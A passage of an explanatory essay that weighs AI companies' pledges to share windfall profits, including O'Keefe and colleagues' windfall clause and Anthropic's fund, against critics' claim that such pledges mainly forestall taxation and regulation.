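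Critics say companies make pledges that are hard to enforce because a pledge costs little now, makes a company look responsible and weakens the case for laws that would cost more. O'Keefe and colleagues list advantages like these among the reasons to sign a windfall clause. They argue that it could reduce public hostility and make governments less likely to tax or seize a company. They also suggest that people who expected to benefit might press governments to leave the company alone. OpenAI helped fund the report, and the lead author gave an OpenAI email address.

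They give a historical example that fits the critics' explanation well. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

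A company might find such a bargain attractive. Giving away 5% of its shares costs the other shareholders 5% of after-tax profits, about as much as raising the federal corporate tax rate from 21% to 25% would. The company would therefore break even if the pledge prevented a four-point tax rise, and gain if it prevented anything larger. But even if the pledge were certain to stop Sanders's bill, giving away 5% for that purpose alone would be worthwhile only if the bill had at least a 10% chance of passing. It has almost no chance, so fear of that bill can't explain Anthropic's fund, although fear of future taxes and rules might.

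Companies have other reasons to pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a credible promise to share could help a company hire them. Some founders may also believe in sharing.

The companies reply that their pledges fill a gap that governments have left. Anthropic created its trust because it thought the law lagged behind the technology, and AP reports that the company has been open to ideas like a public stake in AI companies. OpenAI proposed a public fund, which a government would have to set up. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a voluntary promise can reach people abroad, whom national taxes seldom benefit, and that governments may be unable to agree on a worldwide tax. They don't intend the clause to replace taxation, and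 they suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause.

This reply is stronger for the windfall clause than for the pledges companies have made. The clause would give way to a global tax, so it can't easily be used as an argument against one. The announced terms of Anthropic's fund include no such provision, and nobody outside the company can yet enforce the pledge. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which answers the fear that the fund itself would buy influence, but the restriction doesn't cover the rest of the company's money.
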